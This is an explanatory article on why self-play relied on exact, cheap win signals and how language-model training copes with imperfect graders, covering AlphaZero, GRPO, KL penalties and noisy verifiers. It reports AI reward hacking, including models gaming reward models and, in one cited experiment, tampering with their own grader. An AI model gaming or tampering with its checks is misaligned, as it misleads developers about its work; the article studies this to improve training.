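# Why self-play needed cheap, exact win signals, and what replaces them in other domains

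## Self-play, rewards and outcome signals

In self-play, a computer program generates its own training practice, either by playing against copies of itself or by setting itself problems to solve. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. The rules of those games determine who has won, and a computer can apply them to a finished game almost instantly and without error.

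Most work that people want AI systems to do has no such verdict. Nobody can compute whether a legal brief is persuasive or a treatment plan is wise. Developers training a system on such tasks need a stand-in for the final score, such as human ratings, another AI model's opinion, an answer key or a set of software tests. How well a stand-in works depends on how training uses the score.

### Learning from a score

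Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries something and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it went. Training changes the program's policy, the part that chooses its next move, so that the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole process. A program playing crosses keeps a table with its current estimate of the chance of winning from every board position. Positions with three crosses in a row get a 1. Positions with three noughts in a row get a 0, and so do full boards with no winner, if a draw counts as a failure. Every other position starts with a guess of 0.5. On most turns the program makes the move that leads to the highest entry. Occasionally it moves at random, because otherwise it would never visit good positions whose entries are too low.

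After each ordinary move, the program shifts the entry for the earlier position a small part of the way towards the entry for the later one. With a step of one tenth, a position at 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55. The next time a game passes through the position before that one, its entry rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the verdicts on finished boards come to affect the entries for the opening moves. Only those verdicts come from outside the program, and all the other numbers in the table derive from them, so a faulty check for three in a row would eventually distort the opening entries as well. An outcome signal is a verdict on a finished attempt that training uses as the reward.

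The program also needs an opponent. Against a fixed, careless one, it will learn to exploit that opponent's particular mistakes and little else. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so it gets stronger as the program does, and every game provides experience from both sides of the board. Noughts and crosses, chess and Go are also zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. One result therefore scores both players, and two copies cannot both raise their scores by cooperating. A program that sets itself problems lacks this protection because no opponent loses when it scores well, so it needs another way to judge its solutions.

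### Training a language model on graded answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, lists several ways this set-up differs from a game. The model starts with a great deal of ability from earlier training on text, whereas a game program may start from random play. A complete attempt usually consists of one prompt and one answer. The reward normally applies to the whole answer, even if it is thousands of tokens long.

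A bare score is hard to learn from. Seven out of ten is a poor result on an easy question and an excellent one on a hard question, so the training method needs some idea of what to expect. One older approach trains a second neural network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. For answer number *i*, which earned the reward *r*, the credit (researchers call it the advantage) is

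$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Training then makes answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely, in proportion to the credit. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability.

Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a mathematics question, and the four right ones earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer were right, it would get about +3.9. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every answer scores exactly the average and the model can learn nothing from the grades. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, including the sound steps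 of a solution that went wrong on its last line.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers got the same grade. The RLHF Book describes a variant that omits the division, but without it, a hard question with a single success, which may be the most instructive kind, counts for less.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and sixteen answers per question, for a total of roughly 5.3 million graded answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method remains in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same calculation, with a reward of 1 when an answer is equivalent to the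 reference answer and 0 otherwise.

### Target and proxy

The target is what the developer wants, and the proxy is the measurable thing that earns the reward. In noughts and crosses they are the same, but when a developer wants helpful answers and rewards high ratings, they can differ.

The important property of a proxy is how it ranks answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the target's ordering of answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the limiting case of a proxy that always equals the target plus some constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so choosing answers by it does no damage. GRPO would cancel the constant anyway when it subtracts the group average.

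When the grader ranks answers wrongly, the damage depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours high scores. A rare flaw in the grader hardly matters if nobody selects for high scores, but under strong pressure the model may routinely produce the flawed answers that score well. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

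Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the "true reward", a hypothetical reward that a developer would be happy to optimise. Wahi objects that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged, and cites a production system in which an automated change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate on one of an AI grader's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. The wider definition seems more useful, since a developer who relied on that pass rate would have been badly misled even though nothing got worse.

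Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while performance on the target falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training questions and badly on new ones. As the RLHF Book explains, an overoptimised model may score well on the proxy for new questions too. Because the fault is in the proxy, testing the model on new questions scored by the same proxy will not reveal the problem.

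### Limiting drift, and choosing the best of several answers

A common way to limit overoptimisation is to penalise the model for moving away from the model that training started with. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures this movement. For each answer the trained model produces, the logarithm of its probability under the starting model is subtracted from the logarithm of its probability under the trained model, and the divergence is the average of these differences. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the only change is that the model opens half its answers with "Certainly" instead of a tenth, the divergence is about 0.5.

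Training then maximises the reward minus a coefficient times the divergence. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. According to the RLHF Book, many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

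The penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point, which does not necessarily limit error. Wahi points out that a small move can be enough to concentrate the model's answers on a nearby exploit, while a large one may lead to answers that the grader still scores accurately.

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without any training. In best-of-n they have the model write *n* answers, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The model itself stays as it was. The procedure still shifts the answers that users see, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that the resulting KL divergence is at most

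$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 16 answers the limit is about 1.8, and with 1,000 it is only about 5.9. Even when the limit is this small, selection can make a rare bad answer much more likely. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that the grader wrongly scores above any honest answer. Best-of-16 will return a trick answer about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

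### Exact signals and cheap signals

The final score of a Go game has two properties that are easy to run together. It is right, and it costs almost nothing.

Two rates describe the accuracy of a signal that accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the signal accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a grader accepts 36 of 40 correct answers and 6 of 60 wrong ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

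Even in simple mathematics, a verifier can reject correct answers, which lowers its true-positive rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares answers character by character. It would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the answer key has the equal expression (6 − e²)/6e². Software tests can have the opposite problem and accept an incorrect program, since it may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. The two kinds of error do different amounts of harm in training.

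An exact signal always agrees with the target, so its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero. Whether a signal is exact depends on the developer's target. The score of a Go game is exact if the aim is to win, but much less so if it is to play games that beginners can learn from.

A signal is cheap if obtaining it takes little time and few resources compared with producing the attempt it grades. Five minutes of software testing is long for an answer that took ten seconds to write, but short for a program that took a model six hours.

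Four cases show how the two properties separate:

- The score of a finished Go game is exact and cheap. A computer counts the board in a fraction of a second.
- A large randomised drug trial that records how long patients live is close to exact, though chance can still make a useless drug look effective. It is also expensive and slow, since it may need thousands of patients and several years.
- A thumbs-up from a chatbot user is cheap and inexact. It takes one click, but it records whether the user liked the reply, and people often ask questions precisely because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.
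- A panel of experts is expensive and inexact. Three cardiologists may need an afternoon to assess one treatment plan and still disagree on whether it is sound, in which case at least one of them is mistaken.

The effort needed to grade each answer limits how many answers a developer can grade. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 5.3 million answers in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would need more than 400 working years. How hard a model can be optimised against a signal depends on the signal's accuracy, because with enough optimisation an inexact signal stops tracking the intended goal. Signals that are inexact but easy to produce are particularly risky, since developers can easily optimise against their errors at scale.

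Developers mostly work with a handful of substitutes for the game score:

- A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human comparisons, so that it predicts which of two answers people would prefer.
- A judge is a language model that a developer instructs to grade an answer.
- A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, which a judge marks one by one.
- A checker is a program that accepts or rejects by fixed rules, such as an answer matcher or a proof checker.
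- Execution feedback is a reward that comes from running the model's work, for instance against software tests.

Many papers use the word "verifier" for judges and checkers alike, which can hide a large difference in reliability.

A single project may need several kinds of reward signal. For mathematics and code, *DeepSeek-R1* used answer matching and test cases instead of neural reward models, which its developers had found open to reward hacking in large training runs. They had no answer key for general helpfulness, so they used reward models, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. They had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

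## How the final score trains AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The versions that played these matches first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and used no human games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) described AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to all three games.

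The principle is the same as in noughts and crosses, but Go has far too many positions for a table with an estimate for each one. A neural network produces the estimates instead, and it generalizes to positions that did not appear in its training.

### Choosing a move

The network takes in a board position and outputs two things. The first, *p*, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves. In Go there are 362, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The second, *v*, is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. In a game without draws, a *v* of +0.3 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning.

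AlphaGo Zero does not play straight from *p*. It first looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition to the tree is called a simulation and has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position. If the game is already over there, the program scores the board by the rules and uses that result instead of *v*.
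3. The program updates the average value of every move along the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

The "most promising" move in the first step is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where *Q(a)* is the average value found so far behind move *a*, *P(a)* is the network's probability for it, *N(a)* is its visit count and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the averages matter more and more.

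After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, π is each move's share of the visits, and the program picks a move at random in those proportions to vary the games. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into *p* at the start of each search, so that it may try any legal move.

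These search probabilities are usually much better than the network's own. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, the finished AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The same network rated 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. That is slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

### Learning from a finished game

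The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, then applies the rules to the final board to get the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero also uses 0 for a draw. The program stores every position with its π and the *z* of the player whose turn it was. The result of a 250-move game with a winner therefore labels 125 positions +1 and 125 positions −1.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

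$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the network's forecast. The second is smallest when *p* matches π, so it trains the network to predict straight away what the search took 1,600 simulations to compute. The third, a regularisation term, penalises large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

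AlphaGo Zero trained on batches of 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating self-play games.

### One position, worked through

Suppose that Black is to move and has only three legal moves. The network gives the position a *v* of +0.3. The other numbers, also invented, are these:

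| Move | *p* before training | Average value *Q* | Visits | π | Training moves *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.29 | 480 | 0.30 | down |
| B | 0.25 | +0.35 | 1,040 | 0.65 | up |
| C | 0.15 | +0.25 | 80 | 0.05 | down |

The network preferred A, but the search found slightly better results after B and spent most of its visits there. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, set the constant *c* to 1.5. With that value, the average plus the bonus is about 0.36 for all three moves. The search tends to equalize these sums because it always visits the move with the highest sum next. This is also why a small difference in average value can produce a large difference in visits.

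Black plays B and eventually loses, so *z* is −1. The squared error is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, and training on this one game moves *v* slightly down from +0.3 towards −1. If Black won 65% of the games from positions like this one, the upward pushes from wins and the downward pushes from losses would balance at +0.3.

Meanwhile *p* moves towards π, which makes B more likely even though Black played B and lost. If Black had won, *v* would have moved up, but the update to *p* would have been the same. GRPO, by contrast, makes every token in a failed answer less likely. In AlphaGo Zero, losing because of a blunder on move 180 does not directly make a good choice on move 60 less likely.

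The defeat affects B indirectly. The positions that followed B in this game are also labelled as losses for Black, so the network learns to rate them lower for Black. The next search that explores positions after B includes those lower values in B's average. If that average fell from +0.35 to +0.20, most visits would go to A, and *p* would then shift toward A.

### Where the result enters

AlphaGo Zero uses the result of a finished game, as determined by the rules, in three ways. The result is the training target for *v*, it replaces *v* whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, and it decides the 400-game matches between networks. The matches turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero always generates games with its latest network, and when Tian and colleagues trained small networks by each method for 12 hours, the one trained without matches won 100–0, which they attributed to the time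 saved.

The rest of the system's knowledge of good play comes from those results. The search uses *p* and *v* to produce its probabilities, *p* is trained to match those probabilities, and *v* is trained to predict *z*. Without *z*, the search probabilities, *p* and *v* could be fully consistent with one another and still be wrong about who is winning.

DeepMind also gave AlphaGo Zero the rules for which moves are legal and what position each produces. It designed the network for a square grid, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a Go position's value. None of this indicates which moves are good. DeepMind even let the program fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all earlier programs had a rule against it.

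A random network can't judge positions, so at first only the last few moves of a game can benefit from real scores. Tian and colleagues therefore expected their program to learn the endgame first and the opening last. They tracked how often the network in training chose the same move as a strong earlier network. Opening moves lagged, partly because of some early overfitting, but the middle game and the endgame improved at almost the same rate. The influence of the final score evidently doesn't have to spread back through the game one move at a time, probably because the network can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones elsewhere.

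A single win or loss is also weak evidence about any particular position. The result is exact, but Black may have lost because of a mistake made much later. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on the open-source program KataGo, calls it "one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo's network therefore also learns to predict who will own each point of the final board and the winning margin. If Black lost because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership record shows where the error was, which a −1 alone cannot do. In two-day test runs, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without these extra targets. The targets are as exact as the result, since a computer reads them off the same final board.

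### A learned judge inside the program

During a search, the program rarely reaches the end of a game, so nearly all the values it averages come from *v*, a learned estimate that is sometimes wrong. Because the search favours moves that lead to high values, it tends to steer towards positions that *v* overrates.

The search averages the network's evaluations of many positions, which gives some protection against errors in them. Traditional chess programs follow the best line of play for each side, which can carry the largest error in the tree through to the final decision. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue in their 2017 AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, that errors tend to cancel when a search averages many evaluations. But averaging does little to correct a mistake that the network repeats across many similar positions.

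Real results can correct such a mistake. If the network overrates a type of position, the program steers towards it in self-play, loses more often than *v* predicted, and stores the positions from those losses with a *z* of −1. Training then lowers *v* for that type of position. The more often the search steers towards it, the more losses there are to train on.

A reward model that developers train once and then freeze gets no such correction. In the RLHF Book's basic procedure, developers finish training the reward model before using it to train the language model. If the language model then drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, it keeps getting high scores. The Decoder's article *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports a thought experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo this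 way. People would choose which of two Go boards they preferred, and about 100,000 such choices would train a reward model to replace the result of the game. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Karpathy says that a language model trained against such a proxy "quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model".

There is some direct evidence that self-play corrects mistakes in how a program evaluates positions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, David Silver, who led the work at DeepMind, describes the earlier AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent errors in evaluating certain positions. His team collected 100 of these positions. By the end of its training, AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly, without any special practice on them. When the team restarted training from new random parameters, the program fixed the same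 delusions in roughly the same order.

The team already knew about those errors, however, and self-play can correct *v* only in the kinds of position that self-play produces. Even in those positions, correction can be slow. A ladder is a forced chain of captures that may run right across the board, and beginners learn to read one after a few examples. Tian and colleagues tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout a run of some 20 million games. The program improved but still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as many simulations per move. Researchers have since found larger gaps in self-trained Go programs.

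### The runs

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, which differed in network size and training time, and a separate AlphaZero for each game.

| Program | Training time | Amount of training | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | about 3 days | 4.9 million games | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | about 40 days | 29 million games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
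| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 700,000 steps | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 700,000 steps | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 700,000 steps | won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is the more informative opponent because it used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and hand-written Go features. Stockfish and Elmo were the champion chess and shogi programs of the time. Each AlphaZero training step used 4,096 positions. Training times were short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games.

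To test imitation, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as the smaller AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the smaller self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger one after forty. Yet the smaller self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

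Predicting an expert's move is a proxy for playing well. It fully rewards copying the expert's mistakes and gives no reward for finding a better move. The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-imitating network. Always guessing 50% would score 0.25. This comparison is less fair to imitation, because DeepMind gave outcome prediction very little weight when training the human-imitating network, to stop it from memorising results.

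### Scoring a game without human judgement

Human Go players normally stop playing before they have settled everything on the board. They agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove them before counting. A program that starts from random play cannot make such an agreement, and under the usual human rules a game that stops too early has no well-defined score.

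For self-play, AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out in ten short statements on his page *The game of Go*. Each player scores one point for every stone of their colour on the board, and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to stones of that colour. The score can therefore be counted without judging which stones are dead. White usually receives a bonus for moving second, and a bonus such as 7.5 points makes ties impossible.

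Under Tromp–Taylor rules, a doomed stone still counts unless the opponent captures it before the game ends. Suppose Black has surrounded ten connected points, one of which holds a doomed white stone. Two human players would remove the stone and give Black ten points. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the stone scores a point for White, and the nine empty points score for nobody because they touch both colours. Black therefore has to capture the stone. The extra moves don't lower Black's score, since a black stone inside Black's area is worth as much as an empty point there.

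Other ways of scoring are harder to automate. Japanese-style territory scoring, for example, counts surrounded empty points but not the stones around them. For this kind of scoring, KataGo's rules add two clean-up phases between normal play and the final count.

Some games might also go on almost forever. AlphaGo Zero ended games at 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the position as it stood. AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws, so a player about to win one would have received 0 instead of +1.

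### Resigning without corrupting the result

To avoid wasting computing time on hopeless games, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimates of both the current position and the best next move fell below a threshold. This is risky for training because the network's own estimates then determine *z*, instead of the final score, so a wrong estimate can go uncorrected.

DeepMind switched resignation off in 10% of self-play games and played them to the end to measure how often a player who would have resigned could still have won. The program automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep the share of such mistakes below 5%. The training signal was therefore very nearly exact, and its error rate was known.

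Tian and colleagues used the same 5% limit, but early in training their network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. Training on too few Black wins could then have reinforced the network's bias towards White. Their system prevented this by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins for training.

They also thought that resignation, besides saving time, focuses training on openings and middle games once the network has learned the basics. KataGo gets much of that benefit without using its network's estimates to decide any results. Its self-play games always run to the end, but once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, the program searches less on each move and keeps fewer of the positions for training. Wu found that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning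 and gives cleaner, less biased results to learn from.

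## Which errors in a reward signal do harm

Whether a policy can learn to cause an error in its reward matters more than how often the error occurs. DeepMind allowed up to 5% of AlphaGo Zero's resignations to be mistakes, and the program still became superhuman. But some language models have collapsed in training even though their graders made few mistakes at the start.

### Random and exploitable errors

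*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a grader that reverses one verdict in ten by chance makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

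Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. If an answer key has the wrong answer to one question, the grader rewards that answer every time, but the model learns no trick that works on other questions.

Suppose that a grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and that its true-positive rate (TPR) is the same for every correct answer and its false-positive rate (FPR) the same for every wrong one. The expected reward is then

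$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times [1 \text{ if correct, else } 0]$$

Every answer gets the first term, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, leaving only the difference between the two rates to learn from. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, correct answers earn 0.4 more than wrong ones on average. A single verdict is unreliable, but the difference becomes clear over thousands of answers. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the difference would be half as large, and detecting it equally clearly would take between four and five times as many graded answers.

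Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under this assumption. In their simplified model, the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference decides the direction of learning. If it is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the grader. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy rose or fell as the sign predicted.

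The noise still affects how fast the model learns. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps, so reducing that share a hundredfold takes ten times as many steps. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the share eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as many steps.

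### When some wrong answers pass more often than others

The effect is different if the false-positive rate varies between types of error. Suppose a policy gives correct answers 20% of the time, plain errors 79% and convincing errors 1%. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers, 10% of the plain errors and 98% of the convincing ones. Its overall false-positive rate on these answers is about 11%, which looks acceptable.

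We can imitate training by multiplying each share by exp(*k* × acceptance rate), where *k* represents optimisation pressure, and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| *k* | Correct | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 96.5% |
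| 200 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 97.9% |

Accuracy peaks at about 94% when *k* is near 9, then falls while the acceptance rate keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. If the grader had accepted every kind of wrong answer at the same 11% rate, accuracy would have reached 94% at *k* = 5 and almost 100% at *k* = 50.

The false-positive rate also changes during training, even though the grader stays the same. At *k* = 5 it is already about 55%, because most of the plain errors are gone and half of the remaining wrong answers are convincing. A developer who measured the grader only on the original policy's answers would miss this change.

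The example is too favorable to training because it lets the policy move directly from wrong answers to right ones, which a model can't do if it doesn't know how to solve the problem. Suppose instead that the policy can only choose between the convincing trick and an honest attempt, which produces its present mix of right answers and plain errors. The grader accepts about 27% of honest attempts, so the trick has a much larger advantage. Its share rises from 1% to 26% at *k* = 5 and to 92% at *k* = 10. A trick only has to score better than an honest attempt, which is easy when the task is hard. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could tamper with their own grader, and they succeeded most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

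### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The reweighting in the table also exactly maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, with *k* equal to 1 divided by the penalty coefficient. A coefficient of 0.2 gives the row with 90% accuracy, and 0.005 gives the row with 5%, so a strong enough penalty keeps accuracy high in this example.

But a strong penalty makes random errors more harmful. With a coefficient of 0.2 and an exact grader, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy reaches 97% at the best trade-off between reward and penalty. If random errors reduce TPR − FPR to 0.4, it reaches only 65%, and further training at the same coefficient won't improve it. The errors shrink the reward for being correct but not the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A developer who loosens the penalty to recover that accuracy also makes it easier for the policy to learn exploits.

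Unlike acceptance rates, which cannot exceed 1, a reward model's scores may have no upper limit, and then even a strong KL penalty can fail. For example, the starting model might give a worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model might score that answer 1,000 points above the average. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average score about 10 points higher, though its other answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15, so even a penalty coefficient of 10 would subtract just 1.5 points.

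Whether such answers exist depends on how quickly large scoring errors become rare. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion error is about six standard deviations above the mean, so giving that answer 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.06 standard deviations. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are much more common, and scores grow faster than the penalty as answers become rarer. For any fixed penalty coefficient, some sufficiently rare answer is therefore worth exploiting.

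*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites Kwa and colleagues (2024) and Karwowski and colleagues (2024) on the classical form of Goodhart's law, in which a single optimiser exploits a fixed proxy. The paper's experiments use a self-play system that writes its own training problems, so the data changes along with the policy. When the researchers rewarded a model's answers for agreeing with one another and did not filter out faulty problems, the answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps and were nearly all wrong.

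### Selecting an answer is less forgiving

Random errors in a grader can do more harm when a developer uses it to select answers than when it supplies rewards for training. For example, a grader might accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of 10,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 1,900 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 1% of the attempts are correct, it accepts 95 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so 16% of the accepted answers are correct.

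Generating more attempts until one passes does not help, because the first answer to pass still has only a 16% chance of being correct. Grading each answer again helps if the grading errors are random and independent. An answer that passes twice is then correct 78% of the time, and one that passes three times is correct 99% of the time. If the errors are systematic, the same wrong answers pass again.

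A policy can learn from this grader even when only 1% of its attempts are right, because a correct answer receives, on average, nineteen times as much reward as a wrong one. Over enough attempts, that difference moves the policy toward correct answers.

### Experiments with random errors

Plesner and colleagues tested this kind of noise by training Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three software tests each. They reversed every test result for a chosen share of the groups of answers, selecting new groups each time. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct test results. The maximum score was about 1.

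| Share of groups reversed | Average score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. At 50% noise, the results varied enormously between runs, as expected when the verdicts carry no information about correctness. The small losses at low noise are uncertain too, because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to nearly three points on a 100-point scale.

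Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It turns each answer's GRPO credit into its negative, so if 20% of groups are reversed, the average credit keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Reversing individual test results can scramble the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 0.852 when they reversed 10% of individual results and 0.883 when they reversed 10% of whole groups, although the first figure comes from only two runs.

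Models differ considerably in how well they tolerate reversed rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. At that level the true positive rate still exceeds the false positive rate by 0.4, so the simple theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

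The theory also implies that enough computation should make up for random noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, adding false positives and false negatives to the reward and varying the number of answers per question. A gap in accuracy remained even with much more computation. The idea that noise only increases the number of samples needed therefore describes the idealised model well, but it is optimistic for real training runs, which have fixed budgets and sometimes a KL penalty.

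A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated false positives and false negatives as separate kinds of random noise and derived two adjustments to GRPO. One uses both rates. The other uses only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

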